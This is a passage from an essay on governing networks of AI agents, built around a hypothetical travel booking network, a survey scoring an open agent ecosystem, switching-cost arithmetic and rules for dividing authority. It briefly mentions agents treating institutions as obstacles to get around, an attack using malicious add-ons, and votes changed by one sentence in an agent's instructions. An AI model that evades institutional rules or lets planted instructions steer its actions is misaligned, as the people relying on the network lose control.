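The firms must also decide how soon to settle the rules, whoever holds authority. Ruan (2026) argues in *Governance by Design* that institutions for agents work best if people design them before habits become fixed, and supports this with a survey of OpenClaw, a collection of open agents, add-ons and registries on the internet.

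The survey uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must do four things: obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into four cells and each cell into four again, producing 64 yes-or-no questions about whether public documents show that some function exists. OpenClaw scored at most 19% (12 out of 64), with a sensitivity range of 17% to 30%, and scored zero on coordination between the cells.

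The score is useful as a checklist but hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Each question counts equally, so a missing appeals process lowers the score no more than a minor gap does. A function that exists only on paper also counts as much as one that works, and Ruan describes the 19% as potential rather than working capacity. Without scores for successful institutions such as the IETF, nobody can tell whether 19% is unusually low.

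Ruan also concedes that Parsons's theory assumes societies tend to hold together, whereas some agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around. Ruan therefore uses the theory to specify what a society of agents should contain, not to predict how the agents will behave.

The survey's main limitation is that it covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether early design works better than late design. Ruan does give examples of harm that occurred while institutions were missing, including an attack that involved 1,184 malicious add-ons. But better security checks might have stopped that attack without the other 63 functions.

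Switching costs are a stronger argument for starting early. Suppose the booking network has to choose a format for identifying operators. Today, adopting one costs each of the hundred firms €1,000, or €100,000 in total. In three years there may be a thousand firms, and changing their more complicated software may cost each of them €3,000, or €3 million in total. The firms would know more by then, so assume they would choose correctly.

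If the firms choose now and have a probability *w* of choosing wrongly, their expected cost is €100,000 plus *w* times the €3 million cost of replacing the format later. Choosing now is cheaper than waiting, which costs €3 million, if *w* is below about 97%. If the charter forbids replacing the format and a wrong one does €10 million of damage over its life, choosing now is cheaper only if *w* is below 29%.

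These figures leave out any harm a bad format does before it is replaced and any fraud committed while there is no format. Including the harm would make waiting look better, while including the fraud would make waiting look worse. But the figures show that acting early and making a rule permanent are separate decisions. METRC's designers acted early in a market that nobody understood, and the system recovered because regulators could still change it. The network should decide early how it identifies operators, keeps records and reviews its rules, and leave figures such as the refund period easier to change.

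Designing the rules early also favours whoever is already present. Today's travel firms would write rules for firms and travellers that arrive later. A compulsory review after three years, with votes for members that joined in the meantime, would reduce this advantage while still giving the network rules from the start.

### Three changes under divided authority

One way to divide authority in the booking network would be to let engineers and their agents decide message formats, let the member firms decide the terms on which they trade with one another, and have public law set what the firms owe to outsiders. Changing this division would require the agreement of both the firms and an assembly of the people affected. Each of the following changes tests a different part of the arrangement.

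Suppose an agent proposes that every cancellation message should state a reason, using one of five codes. Agents can draft the new message field and test it against every firm's software, and an engineer can approve it. Travellers don't need to help decide which code stands for bad weather.

A data field that looks technical can work as a liability rule. If the refund rule excuses sellers in bad weather, for example, whoever picks the code for that field may decide who pays. The network could therefore allow any five firms, or the assembly, to refer a format change to a higher level within 14 days. Most changes would go through unopposed. Firms might use referrals to delay changes they disliked, so the charter would have to limit how many referrals each firm could support in a year.

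Suppose firm B's agent sells a seat that does not exist, and the members propose a liability rule under which travellers bear the loss unless they complain within 48 hours. All one hundred firms might vote for this, but unanimity protects only those who vote, and travellers have no vote. The firms' expertise is no reason to let them decide either, because the main question is who should pay, not how to detect the error.

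A legislature has the better claim to decide this. Hadfield treats it as a matter for law whether an agent's user or the developer of its model is liable. The law could make firm A refund the traveller at once, and the members could then decide how firms A and B share the cost. This keeps each decision with people who have a stake in it, and the traveller does not have to find out whose agent made the mistake.

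Bookings that cross borders are more complicated because the countries involved may have different rules. A traveller in Brazil, for example, may book a flight to Portugal through an agency in Ireland. The network could promise every traveller the protection of the laws of the country where she lives. Sellers would then need to know 40 or 50 sets of rules, which agents could look up more easily than people. But a seller might refuse customers from countries with strict laws, and those governments would have to decide whether the protection was worth the loss of choice.

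**The amendment rule.** The power to assign decisions to a level needs at least as much protection as any decision it covers. Suppose two thirds of the firms want the power to decide which changes count as technical. With that power, they could classify a change to the 48-hour deadline as a change to a message format and send it to their own engineers, which would undermine the other safeguards.

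If the change also needed the assembly's consent, the firms could not make it alone, and the assembly could not rewrite the firms' commercial terms without their agreement. However, useful reforms may fail, and the steward's panel would gain influence because its interpretations would be harder to overrule. Giving every affected government a veto as well would probably prevent all change. Governments do not need one, since their courts can refuse to apply a clause that conflicts with national law.

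Agents could still draft the amendment and simulate its effects, but people should cast the votes themselves. A single sentence in an agent's instructions can change its vote, and an error in this rule would affect every later decision. Such votes would also be rare enough that even the owner of the small hotel could find time for one every year or two, particularly if the network paid her.
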